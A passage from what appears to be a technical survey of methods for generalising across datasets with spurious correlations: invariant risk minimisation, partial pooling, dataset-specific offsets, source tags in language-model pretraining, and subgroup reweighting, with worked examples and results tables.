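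The two-feature model shows what the penalty detects. Take a score with weight a on the core feature and b on the source feature, and suppose the loss is the usual log loss. Since the noises are normal with variance 1, the multiplier that turns this score into correct log-odds in a dataset with relation β is 2(a + bβ)/(a² + b²). For the weights (2, 2) this comes to (1 + β)/2:

| β | Best multiplier, weights (2, 2) | Best multiplier, weights (2, 0) |
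|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |

A model with weights (2, 2) is underconfident where β is 2 and overconfident where β is 0, so it is penalized in both datasets. The core-only model has no penalty in any dataset. If any two datasets in the pool have different values of β, the multiplier can be 1 in both only when b is 0. A score that is always zero also has no penalty, but the loss term rules it out.

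This works so well partly because of the log loss, and a zero penalty does not prove invariance in general. With squared error and datasets where β is 1 and 2, the weights (−1/7, 3/7) rely mainly on the source feature, but they also have zero penalty and the same average loss as the best core-only model.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, which they built from handwritten digits in four steps:

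1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0, and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip a quarter of the labels at random, so that a perfect reader of digits is right only 75% of the time.
3. Colour each image red or green to match its label, with exceptions in 20% of cases in one training dataset and 10% in the other.
4. Make the test dataset the same way, but with exceptions in 90% of cases.

Colour therefore predicts the label correctly 85% of the time on average in training and 10% of the time in testing, whereas shape does so 75% of the time in all three datasets. A model that uses only colour and fits the pooled training data will assign a probability of 85% to the label it predicts. The correct probability is 80% in one training dataset and 90% in the other, so the model's score (the log-odds) must be multiplied by about 0.80 in the first and 1.27 in the second to give the correct probability.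 For a model that uses only shape, the multiplier is 1 in both.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM behaved much as expected from the design. Its training accuracy was slightly above 85%, the most that colour and shape together allow, so it must also have memorised some of the labels. IRM's training accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was nearly 50 points higher. That was still six points below the test accuracy of the network that never saw colour. Arjovsky and colleagues found that IRM's scores were not fully invariant, especially at the extremes, where there were few examples for estimating the difference between datasets.

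The result shows that the penalty can remove a strong shortcut using only a ten-point difference between two datasets. But the shortcut is stronger than the true signal, its relation to the label reverses in the test data, and the noise is the same in every dataset. Choosing λ is also difficult. In DomainBed, IRM's large lead on this benchmark depended on the oracle rule.

### Other things to hold constant

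Related methods have the same aim but require something else to match across datasets. The suitable method depends on how the datasets differ and on whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features.

| Method | What should match | Where it fits | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | Distribution of errors | Measured causes of the label | Label noise that varies |
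| IRM | Best final classifier | Causes of the label; also its effects, if label frequencies are equal | Label frequencies that vary, when features are effects |
| Risk extrapolation | Average loss | Stable relation, equally noisy everywhere | Datasets of unequal difficulty |
| Matching features | Distribution of features | Same label frequencies and same mix of cases | Label frequencies that vary |
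| Matching features within each label | Distribution of features given the label | Effects of the label | A changing mix of inputs, when features are causes |
| Environment invariant linear least squares | Zero correlation between errors and each variable used | Linear relations among measured variables | Relations that differ only in non-linear ways |

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) extends robust optimisation, which minimises the worst weighted average of the losses on the training datasets, by allowing negative weights. This prepares the model for datasets that differ in the same direction as the training ones but by more. On Colored MNIST, a rule that predicts from colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training dataset and 10% in the other. An average without negative weights cannot exceed 20%, but a weight of 8 on the first and −7 on the second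 gives 90%, the rule's error in the test dataset. The simpler version, V-REx, adds a penalty proportional to the variance of the losses across datasets, so that training favours models that do equally well on all of them.

*Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) reports that the creators of risk extrapolation argue it can cope with input shift where IRM fails. This is plausible. If two hospitals differ only in their patients' ages, the whole image already satisfies IRM's constraint, so the constraint does nothing to improve predictions for the age group with fewer examples, whereas V-REx would penalise the higher loss.

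However, equal losses are the wrong target when one dataset is noisier than another. In the example with noise variances of 10 and 20, the correct predictor has squared errors of 10 and 20, so V-REx penalises it. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) objected that V-REx lacked a theoretical justification and proposed a slightly different penalty that has one.

Methods such as CORAL instead match the distribution of features across datasets. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this forces the distribution of predictions to match too, which is a mistake when label frequencies differ, as they do between Mount Sinai and the NIH. Pneumonia rates at the two hospitals differ by 33 points, so if a model calls the same share of patients positive at both, its two error rates must add up to at least 33 points, however good its features are.

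Matching the features separately for each label avoids that problem. It suits a feature like the cloudy patch, which IRM handles poorly because no single classifier is best at both hospitals. IRM has the advantage when the inputs determine the label, as when annotators label photographs by looking at them. The mix of photographs with a given label can then vary between datasets while the labelling rule stays the same, and matching within labels would discard good features.

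Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, return to measured variables and linear models. Their method, EILLS, chooses weights b to minimise

Σ_e E_e[(y − b·x)²] + γ · Σ_j Σ_e (E_e[(y − b·x) x_j])²,

where E_e is the average in dataset e, γ sets the strength of the penalty, and j runs only over variables with non-zero weights. The penalty is zero when the errors are uncorrelated with every variable the model uses, in every dataset. If they were correlated with one of them, some dataset would favour a different weight on it.

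EILLS is stricter than IRMv1, which tests only whether scaling the whole score would help. The weights (−1/7, 3/7) pass IRMv1's test under squared error because the correlations for the two features cancel, but EILLS penalises them because it checks each feature separately.

When the hospitals differ only in smoking, invariant causal prediction returns smoking alone. EILLS would use both smoking and coughing, because their weights are the same at both hospitals and together they predict better. Using both is better if coughing reflects damage in the same way elsewhere, but data from these two hospitals can't show whether it does. Fan and colleagues prove that EILLS recovers the true weights when every subset containing a spurious variable has different best weights in at least two datasets. Even then, EILLS tests only linear relations. *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data*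 (2026) notes that reaching the minimum ensures constant linear weights, which is a weaker condition than a constant average label for given values of the variables.

All these methods can discard information that would have helped. Gu and colleagues imagine a background that matches the animal in 95% of photographs in one dataset and 70% in another. An invariant model ignores the background because the percentage varies. This is right if the background always misleads in the next dataset, but it probably reduces accuracy wherever the match is above 50%. They propose a compromise that penalises each variable according to how much the predictions vary across datasets when the model includes it. An engineer can set the penalty anywhere from zero, which gives ordinary pooled regression, to a large value, which gives the causal solution under suitable conditions.

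### A test on text

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, by Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), is the most direct recent test of where IRM helps. They planted shortcuts in three text collections: Amazon book reviews labelled as helpful or unhelpful, AG News articles on four topics, and IMDB plot descriptions of thrillers and romances. A frozen language model, DistilBERT, turned each text into 768 numbers. ERM and IRMv1 each trained only a linear classifier on these numbers, so any difference between their results came from the training objective.

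They created the shortcuts in three ways. In the label-generated version, the label determined which word, such as "pine" or "ash", they inserted before words like "the" throughout the text. The inserted word agreed with the label in 70% of texts in one training dataset, 90% in the other and none in the test. In the confounding version, a hidden factor influenced both the recorded label and the inserted word. In the selection version, they chose training examples instead of inserting words, so that, for instance, romances usually had long descriptions and thrillers short ones, and they included only exceptions to this pattern in the test.

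| Shortcut | Amazon: ERM | Amazon: IRM | AG News: ERM | AG News: IRM | IMDB: ERM | IMDB: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% | 67.2% | 41.7% | 79.8% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% | 63.8% | 24.4% | 69.9% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% | 72.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine comparisons on the reversed data, by 7 to 58 points, but worse in all nine on familiar data, by 2 to 12 points. It worked on the IMDB task even though Grunenwald and colleagues regard the genre as a cause of the text. However, they kept the label frequencies equal throughout, which removes IRM's main difficulty in predicting a cause from its effects. IRM needed only a small difference in shortcut strength between the training datasets, and its accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew.

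These gains are probably larger than an engineer could expect in practice, because Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ by comparing accuracy on reversed data, which is the "oracle" rule again. Their confounding results are also inconsistent. In the runs they used to choose λ, IRM scored about 1 to 3 points below ERM in all twelve confounding settings, even with the best of four penalty strengths, although they describe IRM as consistently better.

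In the same runs, whether IRM helped depended on how well the content predicted the label. With a label-generated shortcut on AG News and no label noise, the content was informative enough for ERM to reach 80.7%, while IRM with the standard penalty reached 73.3%. When Grunenwald and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, the shortcut became more predictive than the content, and ERM fell to 30.9% while IRM rose to 80.5%.

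Grunenwald and colleagues also used a correlation that they hadn't introduced themselves, between gender and profession in online biographies. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and sampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of one training dataset, 80% of the other and none of the test set. They again flipped a quarter of the training labels, because otherwise each profession's vocabulary would have predicted the label much better than gender did. Across ten pairs, average test accuracy was 43% for ERM and 79% for IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are the most alike, IRM raised accuracy from 8% to 47%, which is still worse than guessing.

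The gain was much smaller when the shortcut carried meaning of its own. Grunenwald and colleagues placed Morgan Freeman's name mostly in positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly in negative ones. With a mild penalty (λ = 10), IRM raised overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. With λ = 100, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but overall accuracy fell to 70.4%. The strong penalty also overcorrected, making positive reviews easier to classify when they contained the misleading name.

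In all these experiments, the researchers made the shortcut's strength differ between datasets. Naturally occurring sources may not differ in that way. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In that work, IRM helped little when the datasets were natural genres of text and did better when researchers built them to differ in a known bias.

Lopez-Paz now concedes that the evidence for IRM over ERM "was limited", and blames the difficulty of the optimisation and how little information a single label gives about which features a model used. *Against All Likelihood* proposes looking for invariance in the answers of language models instead. The model would answer the same question from several perspectives, such as those of three medical specialists, and keep only what the answers have in common. This is a sketch without experiments, and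 Lopez-Paz notes that different prompts to one model are not independent sources, so they can't expose an error that runs through all its training data.

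## The case for giving each dataset parameters of its own

Invariant learning discards any relation that changes from one dataset to another. Another group of methods keeps such relations in parameters specific to each dataset, so that the shared parameters need not represent them.

No single classifier makes the best use of the cloudy patch on the chest X-rays at both Mount Sinai and the NIH, because pneumonia is much more common at Mount Sinai. The pneumonia rate alone gives log-odds of −0.65 at Mount Sinai and −4.41 at the NIH, and the patch adds 3.00, the natural logarithm of 20, at both. A model with one shared weight for the patch and a separate starting value for each hospital therefore gives the correct probability at both.

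### Partial pooling

Statisticians call these mixed-effects, multilevel or hierarchical models. *What are the most important statistical ideas of the past 50 years?* (2020) traces the idea behind them to Laplace and Gauss. *Generative Models* (2022) recommends them for large collections of data because these are often made by combining many small datasets.

*Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling for Tailoring Metric Thresholds* (2018) applies the idea to files from 115 software projects. Pooled regression fits one line, y = a + bx, to all the files. Fitting each project separately gives unreliable lines for projects with few files. The hierarchical model is a compromise in which project j has its own line, y = a_j + b_j x, but the slope and intercept are each a common value plus a random deviation. The model assumes that the deviations are normal with mean zero and estimates their spread from the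 data.

This assumption pulls each dataset's estimate towards the common value, an effect known as shrinkage or partial pooling. *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (2012) gives the strength of the pull as B = V/(V + A), where V is the variance of the estimate due to limited data and A is the variance of the true values between datasets. The final estimate puts weight B on the common value and 1 − B on the dataset's own estimate.

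The source feature in the two-feature model makes a convenient example. A hospital with n X-rays can estimate its β_i with variance 1/n. Suppose that the true β_i vary between hospitals with variance 0.1 around a common value of 0.8, and that three hospitals of different sizes all measure 1.4:

| X-rays | V | B | Final estimate of β_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.35 |
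| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

The smallest hospital moves halfway to the common value, while the largest hardly moves. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009) points out that a model with information about the groups can pull each one towards a fitted regression instead of a single common value. A hospital with mostly inpatients would then move towards the value expected for such hospitals.

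Partial pooling also adjusts how much it pools each relation. The core feature has the same strength at every hospital, so its A is close to zero, B is close to 1, and the model pools it almost completely. A is large when a relation varies between hospitals, so an analyst can use it to see which relations the datasets agree on, though the estimate of A is very rough with only three or four hospitals.

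However, partial pooling doesn't remove a spurious relation from the shared part. In the example, the common value of the source feature is 0.8, the average over hospitals, and any prediction for a new hospital that is based only on the common values will rely on it. Because the model accounts for variation in the relation, it can give a wide margin of error for the new hospital, but the prediction itself still assumes an average hospital and will be wrong if the relation reverses there.

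### Common weights plus offsets

Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, brought the idea to image recognition, with the aim of finding shared weights that work on a dataset the model has never seen. They treated each image collection as a biased sample of one "visual world". Dataset i has weights w + Δ_i, where w is common to all datasets and Δ_i is an offset for that dataset alone. Training chooses them together to minimise

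½‖w‖² + (λ/2) Σ_i ‖Δ_i‖² + C₁ Σ_i L_i(w) + C₂ Σ_i L_i(w + Δ_i).

- L_i is the total loss on the examples in dataset i. It is the loss of a support vector machine (SVM), which penalises examples that the model gets wrong or only narrowly right.
- The first two terms penalise large weights and large offsets. As λ grows, the offsets shrink to zero and the method becomes ordinary pooled training. At λ = 0 nothing ties the datasets' weights together.
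- C₁ sets how much the common weights must succeed on their own, across the whole pool.
- C₂ sets how much each dataset's combined weights must succeed on that dataset.

Khosla and colleagues use only w on a new dataset, which is why they added the C₁ term. An earlier multi-task learning method also used a shared weight vector but never required it to classify anything by itself. Khosla and colleagues found that that vector alone did worse than a plain SVM trained on the pooled data.

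Suppose a feature appears in only k of the datasets, and each of those datasets needs a weight v on it. The two size penalties alone would put a share kλ/(1 + kλ) of v in the common weights and the rest in the offsets. With λ = 1, the common weights take half of v when one dataset has the feature and five-sixths when five do. With λ = 0.1, the shares fall to 9% and 33%. A small λ therefore mostly keeps relations specific to one hospital out of the common weights, but it also moves much of what the hospitals share into the offsets. The C₁ term counteracts this by penalizing common weights that fit the pooled data poorly.

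Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Improve Model Generalization and Robustness to Dataset Bias*, explain why the penalty on w matters. If one hospital's images contain one telltale feature and another hospital's contain a different one, common weights that use both features can fit both hospitals' data well. Training will move the telltale features out of the common weights only if those weights are penalized more heavily than the offsets.

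### Tests of the offsets

Khosla and colleagues tried their method on four image collections, PASCAL2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09, and five kinds of object. On cars, with all four collections in the pool, they measured average precision, which rewards a model for ranking images that contain the object above those that do not:

| Weights | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Separate SVM for each collection | 0.743 |
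| Common weights plus the collection's offset | 0.742 |
| Common weights alone | 0.709 |
| Pooled SVM | 0.699 |

Training one classifier on the pooled collections gave worse results than training on each collection separately, and giving each collection its own offset recovered almost all of the lost performance. When Khosla and colleagues held out one collection for testing, the common weights beat the pooled SVM by 2.8 percentage points on average. On the harder task of locating the object in the image, the gain was 0.7 points.

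The offsets also seem to capture what is particular to each collection. Khosla and colleagues used them to predict which collection an image came from, a task the offsets were not trained for. In seven of eight tests, a collection's own offset identified its images better than any other offset did. The offset for cars in SUN09 gave weight to the sky, because that collection has many cars on open highways.

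The advantage disappeared when the features changed. In *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) re-tested the method on cars, cows, dogs and chairs from a larger set of collections. The common weights usually beat the pooled SVM with hand-designed features similar to those used in 2012, but the pooled SVM usually won with features from a deep network. They suggest that a detailed representation makes the differences between collections more pronounced and leaves less in common between them, while pooling covers more of the ways an object can look. Neither method matched a classifier trained on the test collection itself.

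These deep features came from a network trained earlier on other images, so the split could affect only the final classifier. Zhang and colleagues instead trained the features and the split together, on about 551,000 chest X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital (CheXpert) and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center (MIMIC). They also gave each hospital a multiplier for every shared weight, so that the hospital's own parameters could strengthen or weaken a relation as well as add to it. They trained on two hospitals at a time and tested on the third.

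| Hospital held out | New hospital: pooled | New hospital: common weights | Familiar hospitals: pooled | Familiar hospitals: common weights | Familiar hospitals: with own parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.740 | 0.752 | 0.817 | 0.816 | 0.819 |
| MIMIC | 0.800 | 0.805 | 0.811 | 0.804 | 0.814 |
| CheXpert | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.833 |

The common weights had a slightly lower AUC than pooled training at familiar hospitals and a slightly higher one at the new hospital, as we would expect if the hospital-specific parameters had captured some relations that don't hold elsewhere. The effect is small, though, and splitting the parameters left most of the information about the hospital of origin in the network's features. Even after Zhang and colleagues added data augmentation aimed at differences between hospitals, a simple classifier could identify the hospital from those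 features 93% of the time, compared with 99% for pooled training.

### Why the split is not unique

Adding a vector to the common weights and subtracting it from every offset doesn't change the predictions for any dataset, so something other than the data has to determine the split between common weights and offsets.

Take the two-feature model with two hospitals, where β is 1 and 0.5. The best log-odds weights are (2, 2) at the first and (2, 1) at the second. All of these splits reproduce them:

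| Common weights | Offset, β = 1 | Offset, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |

If we use only the common weights at a new hospital, each row gives a different classifier. The size penalties of Khosla and colleagues select one split, but it is a poor one here. If C₁ is zero, the common weights that minimise their objective always point in the same direction as the average of the datasets' weights, (2, 1.5), so the source feature gets three-quarters as much weight as the core feature. A positive C₁ doesn't solve the problem, because the source feature also helps on the pool as a whole.

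Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2020), in *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition*, choose the split by a geometric rule. They write the weights for dataset i as

w_i = w_c + W_s γ_i,

where w_c is the common part, the k columns of W_s are directions in which the datasets may differ, and γ_i is a list of k numbers saying how far dataset i lies along each direction. The number k is the rank. They then require w_c to be orthogonal (at right angles) to every column of W_s.

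In the example, the two hospitals' weights differ only along (0, 1), so W_s must point that way. Every possible common part has the form (2, t), which is at right angles to (0, 1) only if t = 0, so the rule returns (2, 0), the core-only classifier. Equivalently, (2, 0) is the point nearest the origin on the line through (2, 2) and (2, 1).

| β at a new hospital | Average weights (2, 1.5) | Orthogonal common part (2, 0) |
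|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 84% |
| 0 | 79% | 84% |
| −1 | 58% | 84% |

Piratla and colleagues prove that, in general, requiring the common part to be orthogonal to the specific directions makes it unique. They assume that each dataset's weights are a common vector plus a combination of k specific directions, and that the datasets differ enough to reveal all k. The unique common part is then the true common vector minus the part of it that lies along those directions.

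Like the invariant methods, the rule discards a source feature that helps at both hospitals. Piratla and colleagues justify this by assuming that β at a new hospital may fall outside the range seen in training. If β were certain to stay between 0.5 and 1, the average would be better, as the first two rows show.

The answer also depends on how the network represents its features. Suppose it outputs two numbers, the sum of the core and source features and the source feature alone. The best weights on these are (2, 0) where β is 1 and (2, −1) where β is 0.5. The orthogonality rule again returns (2, 0), but the 2 now applies to the sum, so the source feature also gets a weight of 2. The rule gives a unique split in any representation, but that split is the invariant one only if the network represents core and specific information in orthogonal directions. Piratla and colleagues therefore train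 the features along with the split.

### How many directions to remove

With rank 0, the datasets have no specific part, and the best common part is the plain average of their weights. Averaging reduces the random error in each estimate but keeps the average spurious relation. At the other extreme, where the rank is one less than the number of datasets, the common part is orthogonal to every difference between the datasets' weights, including differences that are only noise.

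Noise in the estimated weights can cause large errors. Suppose the two hospitals estimate their weights as (2.2, 2) and (1.8, 1) instead of (2, 2) and (2, 1). The average is still (2, 1.5), because the errors cancel. But the point nearest to zero on the line through the estimates moves from (2, 0) to about (1.2, −0.5), which makes a high value of the source feature count as evidence against disease. An intermediate rank is meant to remove the few directions in which the datasets truly differ and average out the rest.

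Piratla and colleagues tested this on recordings of spoken words, treating each speaker as a dataset and measuring accuracy on new speakers:

| Rank | 50 speakers | 100 speakers | 200 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled training) | 72.6% | 80.0% | 86.8% |
| 1 | 74.1% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 80.6% | 87.5% |
| 9 | 73.0% | 80.1% | 87.5% |
| 24 | 72.3% | 80.5% | 87.4% |

One direction works best for 50 or 100 speakers. With 200 speakers, the number of directions hardly matters, probably because there are enough speakers to estimate several directions well. The benefit of having a specific part also shrinks as the number of speakers grows. With 1,000 speakers, the method scored 91.3% and pooled training scored 90.8%. Piratla and colleagues suggest that so many speakers may already cover the variation among new ones.

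They split only a network's last layer, and trained it with three terms: a loss for the common weights alone, a loss for each dataset's combined weights, and a penalty for departures from orthogonality. To see which terms mattered, they removed each in turn on a task of recognising handwritten Devanagari characters, treating each of 76 writers as a dataset and testing on new writers.

| Terms in training | Accuracy on new writers |
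|---|---|
| Common loss only (pooled training) | 85.5% |
| Specific loss only | 84.4% |
| Specific loss and orthogonality | 85.3% |
| Common loss and specific loss | 85.8% |
| All three | 87.3% |

When nothing controlled how the weights were split, throwing away the dataset-specific part gave worse results than pooling. Piratla and colleagues think some of the common part had ended up in the specific weights and was lost with them. The 1.8-point gain needed all three terms. This comparison is fairer than many in domain generalisation, because the task had enough writers to set some aside for choosing the settings.

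### Indicators, adapters and experts

One way to give each dataset its own parameters in a large network is to add a site indicator, an extra input that identifies the dataset. If the indicator enters at the final linear layer, it can only shift the starting log-odds, which is enough for the cloudy patch. If it enters earlier, the network can use it to change how it treats any feature. The engineer then has to decide what value to give it for a hospital outside the pool.

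An adapter is a small module added to a network for one dataset or task. Many adapters are low-rank, like the specific part in Piratla and colleagues' method. A layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others has a million weights, but a rank-4 change to it needs only 8,000. But the order of training matters, because if an engineer fits the network to the pool, freezes it and only then trains an adapter for each hospital, the shared network keeps every spurious relation it learned. In the two-feature example, the frozen weights might be (2, 1.5), and the adapters would add or subtract 0.5. This would correct the predictions at both hospitals, but a new hospital, which has no adapter, would still get (2, 1.5).

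These designs assume that a relation holds either in all the datasets or in just one, but some relations could hold only in several hospitals that use the same scanner. Piratla (2023) notes in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* that the set of useful features common to all datasets may shrink as datasets are added, so a model meant to work everywhere may lose accuracy.

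*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) builds a network for such cases. It has six small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each expert contributes for each image. For every pair of datasets, training makes an expert's features match for images with the same label, but mainly where the router sends many of those images from both datasets to that expert. Other penalties encourage the router to favor a few experts for each image and to use all of them overall, and keep the experts different from one another. The router doesn't need to know which dataset an image came from, so it can handle images from a new source.

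Nguyen and colleagues prove that requiring features to match across more datasets can never increase, and may reduce, the information the features carry about the label. The same is true of almost any added constraint, and the proof does not show that the lost information was worth keeping. A model that stops using chest tubes, for example, also loses information about the label. Their experiments on a digit benchmark are better evidence. They increased the number of source datasets while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. Accuracy first rose and then fell for CORAL, which matches features across all datasets. It fell 2.6 points from its peak with a weak matching penalty and 7.9 with a strong one. The expert model's accuracy fell 1.9 points, so sharing within subsets reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

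On four DomainBed benchmarks, the expert model averaged 66.2%, compared with 61.9% for ERM on the same pretrained network. Results on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, help to separate the causes:

| Model | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| ERM, no experts | 86.2% |
| Experts, no matching | 89.1% |
| Experts, matching across all datasets | 87.1% |
| Experts, matching across random subsets | 87.0% |
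| Experts, matching chosen by the router | 90.9% |

The experts alone account for 2.9 points of the 4.7-point gain, and selective matching accounts for the other 1.8. Matching everything gave worse results than no matching, which supports the claim that requiring invariance across all datasets can be too strict. The full method takes about six times as long to train as an earlier expert model on the same network.

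### Source tags in language models

A language model's training text comes from millions of websites, too many for each to have its own module. Developers can instead put the source's name at the start of each document. All the parameters remain shared, but the model can behave differently depending on the name.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, call their version MeCo. They point out that web documents about Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive at the time, range from biographies to jokes about cooking, and that ordinary training treats them all alike. MeCo puts the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document and trains the model to predict the document but not the address. For the last 10% of training, MeCo leaves out the addresses so that the model also learns to work without them.

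A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. Ordinary training reached 55.7% on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo got the same result with a third less data. Gao and colleagues also found gains for models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, though they trained each model only once.

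A model trained with addresses throughout, with no final untagged phase, averaged only 50.3% when tested without them, well below ordinary training. Mixing in 10% untagged text from the start gave 56.4%, almost as good as saving it for the end. The untagged phase does not erase what the model has learned about sources. In a test of common-sense questions without worked examples, the MeCo model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with a trivia site's address and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

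Gao and colleagues got the same average, 56.7%, when they replaced each address with a random string, so the address does not need to mean anything. The addresses seem to help by marking which documents belong together, as the dataset number does in a mixed-effects model.

How finely the tags divide the text appears to matter more. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) trained a model of similar size with several kinds of tag. With full web addresses or detailed quality scores, the model did as well after 60 billion tokens as ordinary training did after 100 billion. Using both gave no lasting benefit over using one. Three broad quality levels made no difference, and neither did 576 combinations of topic and format. Gao and colleagues got about half their usual gain from tags as crude as "org", but they trained each model only once, so a difference of half a point could be chance.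 If the *Beyond URLs* result holds, naming only a handful of large collections may do little to speed up training.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose developers put tags before each training text, giving its content type, language, domain and source. At first they trained the model to predict the tags as well as the text. Later they stopped training it to predict the tags because they assumed it had already learned to use them.

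None of these experiments tests whether tags keep spurious relations out of the shared parameters. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, come closer to testing what a model fails to learn when a tag supplies the answer. They generated artificial text from 32 grammars. Each grammar results from five choices, each between two sets of rules, and a tag can reveal none, one, three or all five of the choices. Half of the training texts had tags and half had blanks in their place. They then gave the models the beginning of a text, without tags, and counted how often the models completed it grammatically.

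| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

With long prompts, partial tags helped by a few points and full tags made little difference. With five-token prompts, the models trained on detailed tags almost always failed. Higuchi and colleagues traced this to the models' failure to recognise the grammar. A simple classifier reading these models' internal states identified the rules no better than chance from such short prompts, but it did much better with the model trained without tags. Without tags, all the models had about the same average error in predicting the next token, so the problem would not have been visible from that measure alone.

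The collapse may be milder on real text, which is much richer than these grammars. But Gao and colleagues would probably have missed it in their main tests, because they put five worked examples before each question, which gave the model plenty of text from which to infer the kind of document.

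## The case for changing the mixture of data

Offsets, adapters and source tags change the model but not the pooled data. Other researchers argue that a network relies on an example's source because some combinations of source and label are common in the pool and others are rare. They therefore correct the proportions and then train an ordinary model.

In the earlier example, hospital A supplied X-rays of 450 diseased and 50 healthy patients, and hospital B supplied the reverse. Balancing the hospitals or the labels would change nothing, because each hospital and each label already accounts for 500 of the 1,000 images. The engineer has to balance the four subgroups defined by hospital and label. Half the patients at each hospital are then diseased, so the hospital no longer predicts the label.

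Two simple ways to do this are undersampling and reweighting. Undersampling discards examples until every subgroup is as small as the smallest, which here leaves 50 images in each and discards 800. Reweighting keeps all the images but multiplies each one's loss by 1/p_g, where p_g is the share of its subgroup g in the pool. A healthy patient from A gets a weight of 20 and a diseased one 2.2, so all four subgroups count equally. Drawing rare subgroups more often during training has the same effect on average. Both methods require the engineer to know the subgroup of every training example, but not of the patients the model later diagnoses.

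### What the majority pays

The two-feature model shows the cost. Suppose that β is 1 for 90% of the examples and −1 for the other 10%, and that we predict y by least squares, with weight a on the core feature c and b on the source feature s. At the best weights, the errors are uncorrelated with both features:

E[c²]·a + E[cs]·b = E[cy]

E[cs]·a + E[s²]·b = E[sy]

Each feature has a mean square of 2, half from the label and half from the noise. E[cy] is 1, while E[cs] and E[sy] both equal the average β, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The equations become 2a + 0.8b = 1 and 0.8a + 2b = 0.8, so a = 1.36/3.36 ≈ 0.405 and b = 0.8/3.36 ≈ 0.238. Accuracy in a group is Φ((a + βb)/√(a² + b²)), which gives 91% for the majority and 64% for the minority.

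If the two groups have equal weight, the average β is 0. The equations then give a = 0.5 and b = 0, and accuracy is 84% in both groups. Weights in between give intermediate results:

| Weight of the minority in training | a | b | Majority | Minority | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (pooled training) | 0.405 | 0.238 | 91% | 64% | 88.7% |
| 20% | 0.451 | 0.165 | 90% | 72% | 88.3% |
| 30% | 0.479 | 0.104 | 88% | 78% | 87.2% |
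| 40% | 0.495 | 0.051 | 86% | 81% | 85.9% |
| 50% (equal weighting) | 0.500 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84.1% |

Among 1,000 patients in the original proportions, a model trained with equal weighting correctly diagnoses 20 more minority patients and 66 fewer majority patients. Equal weighting raises overall accuracy only if the minority makes up more than about 27% of future patients. Doubling the minority's weight from 10% to 20% lowers overall accuracy much less, by 0.4 points, and raises accuracy on the minority by about 9 points.

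This drawback also arises outside this example. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its loss on data like the training data.

### Group DRO

Equal weights work here because the two groups are equally hard. When one subgroup is harder to learn, equal weights can still leave it behind. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training instead. Its aim, as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) put it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, is to find the parameters θ that minimise the loss of the worst subgroup:

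min_θ max_g L_g(θ) = min_θ max_q Σ_g q_g L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss on subgroup g and the weights q_g are non-negative and sum to 1. The two forms are equal because the worst possible choice of q puts all the weight on the subgroup with the highest loss. Training alternates between q and θ:

1. Pick a subgroup g at random, draw an example from it and compute the loss ℓ.
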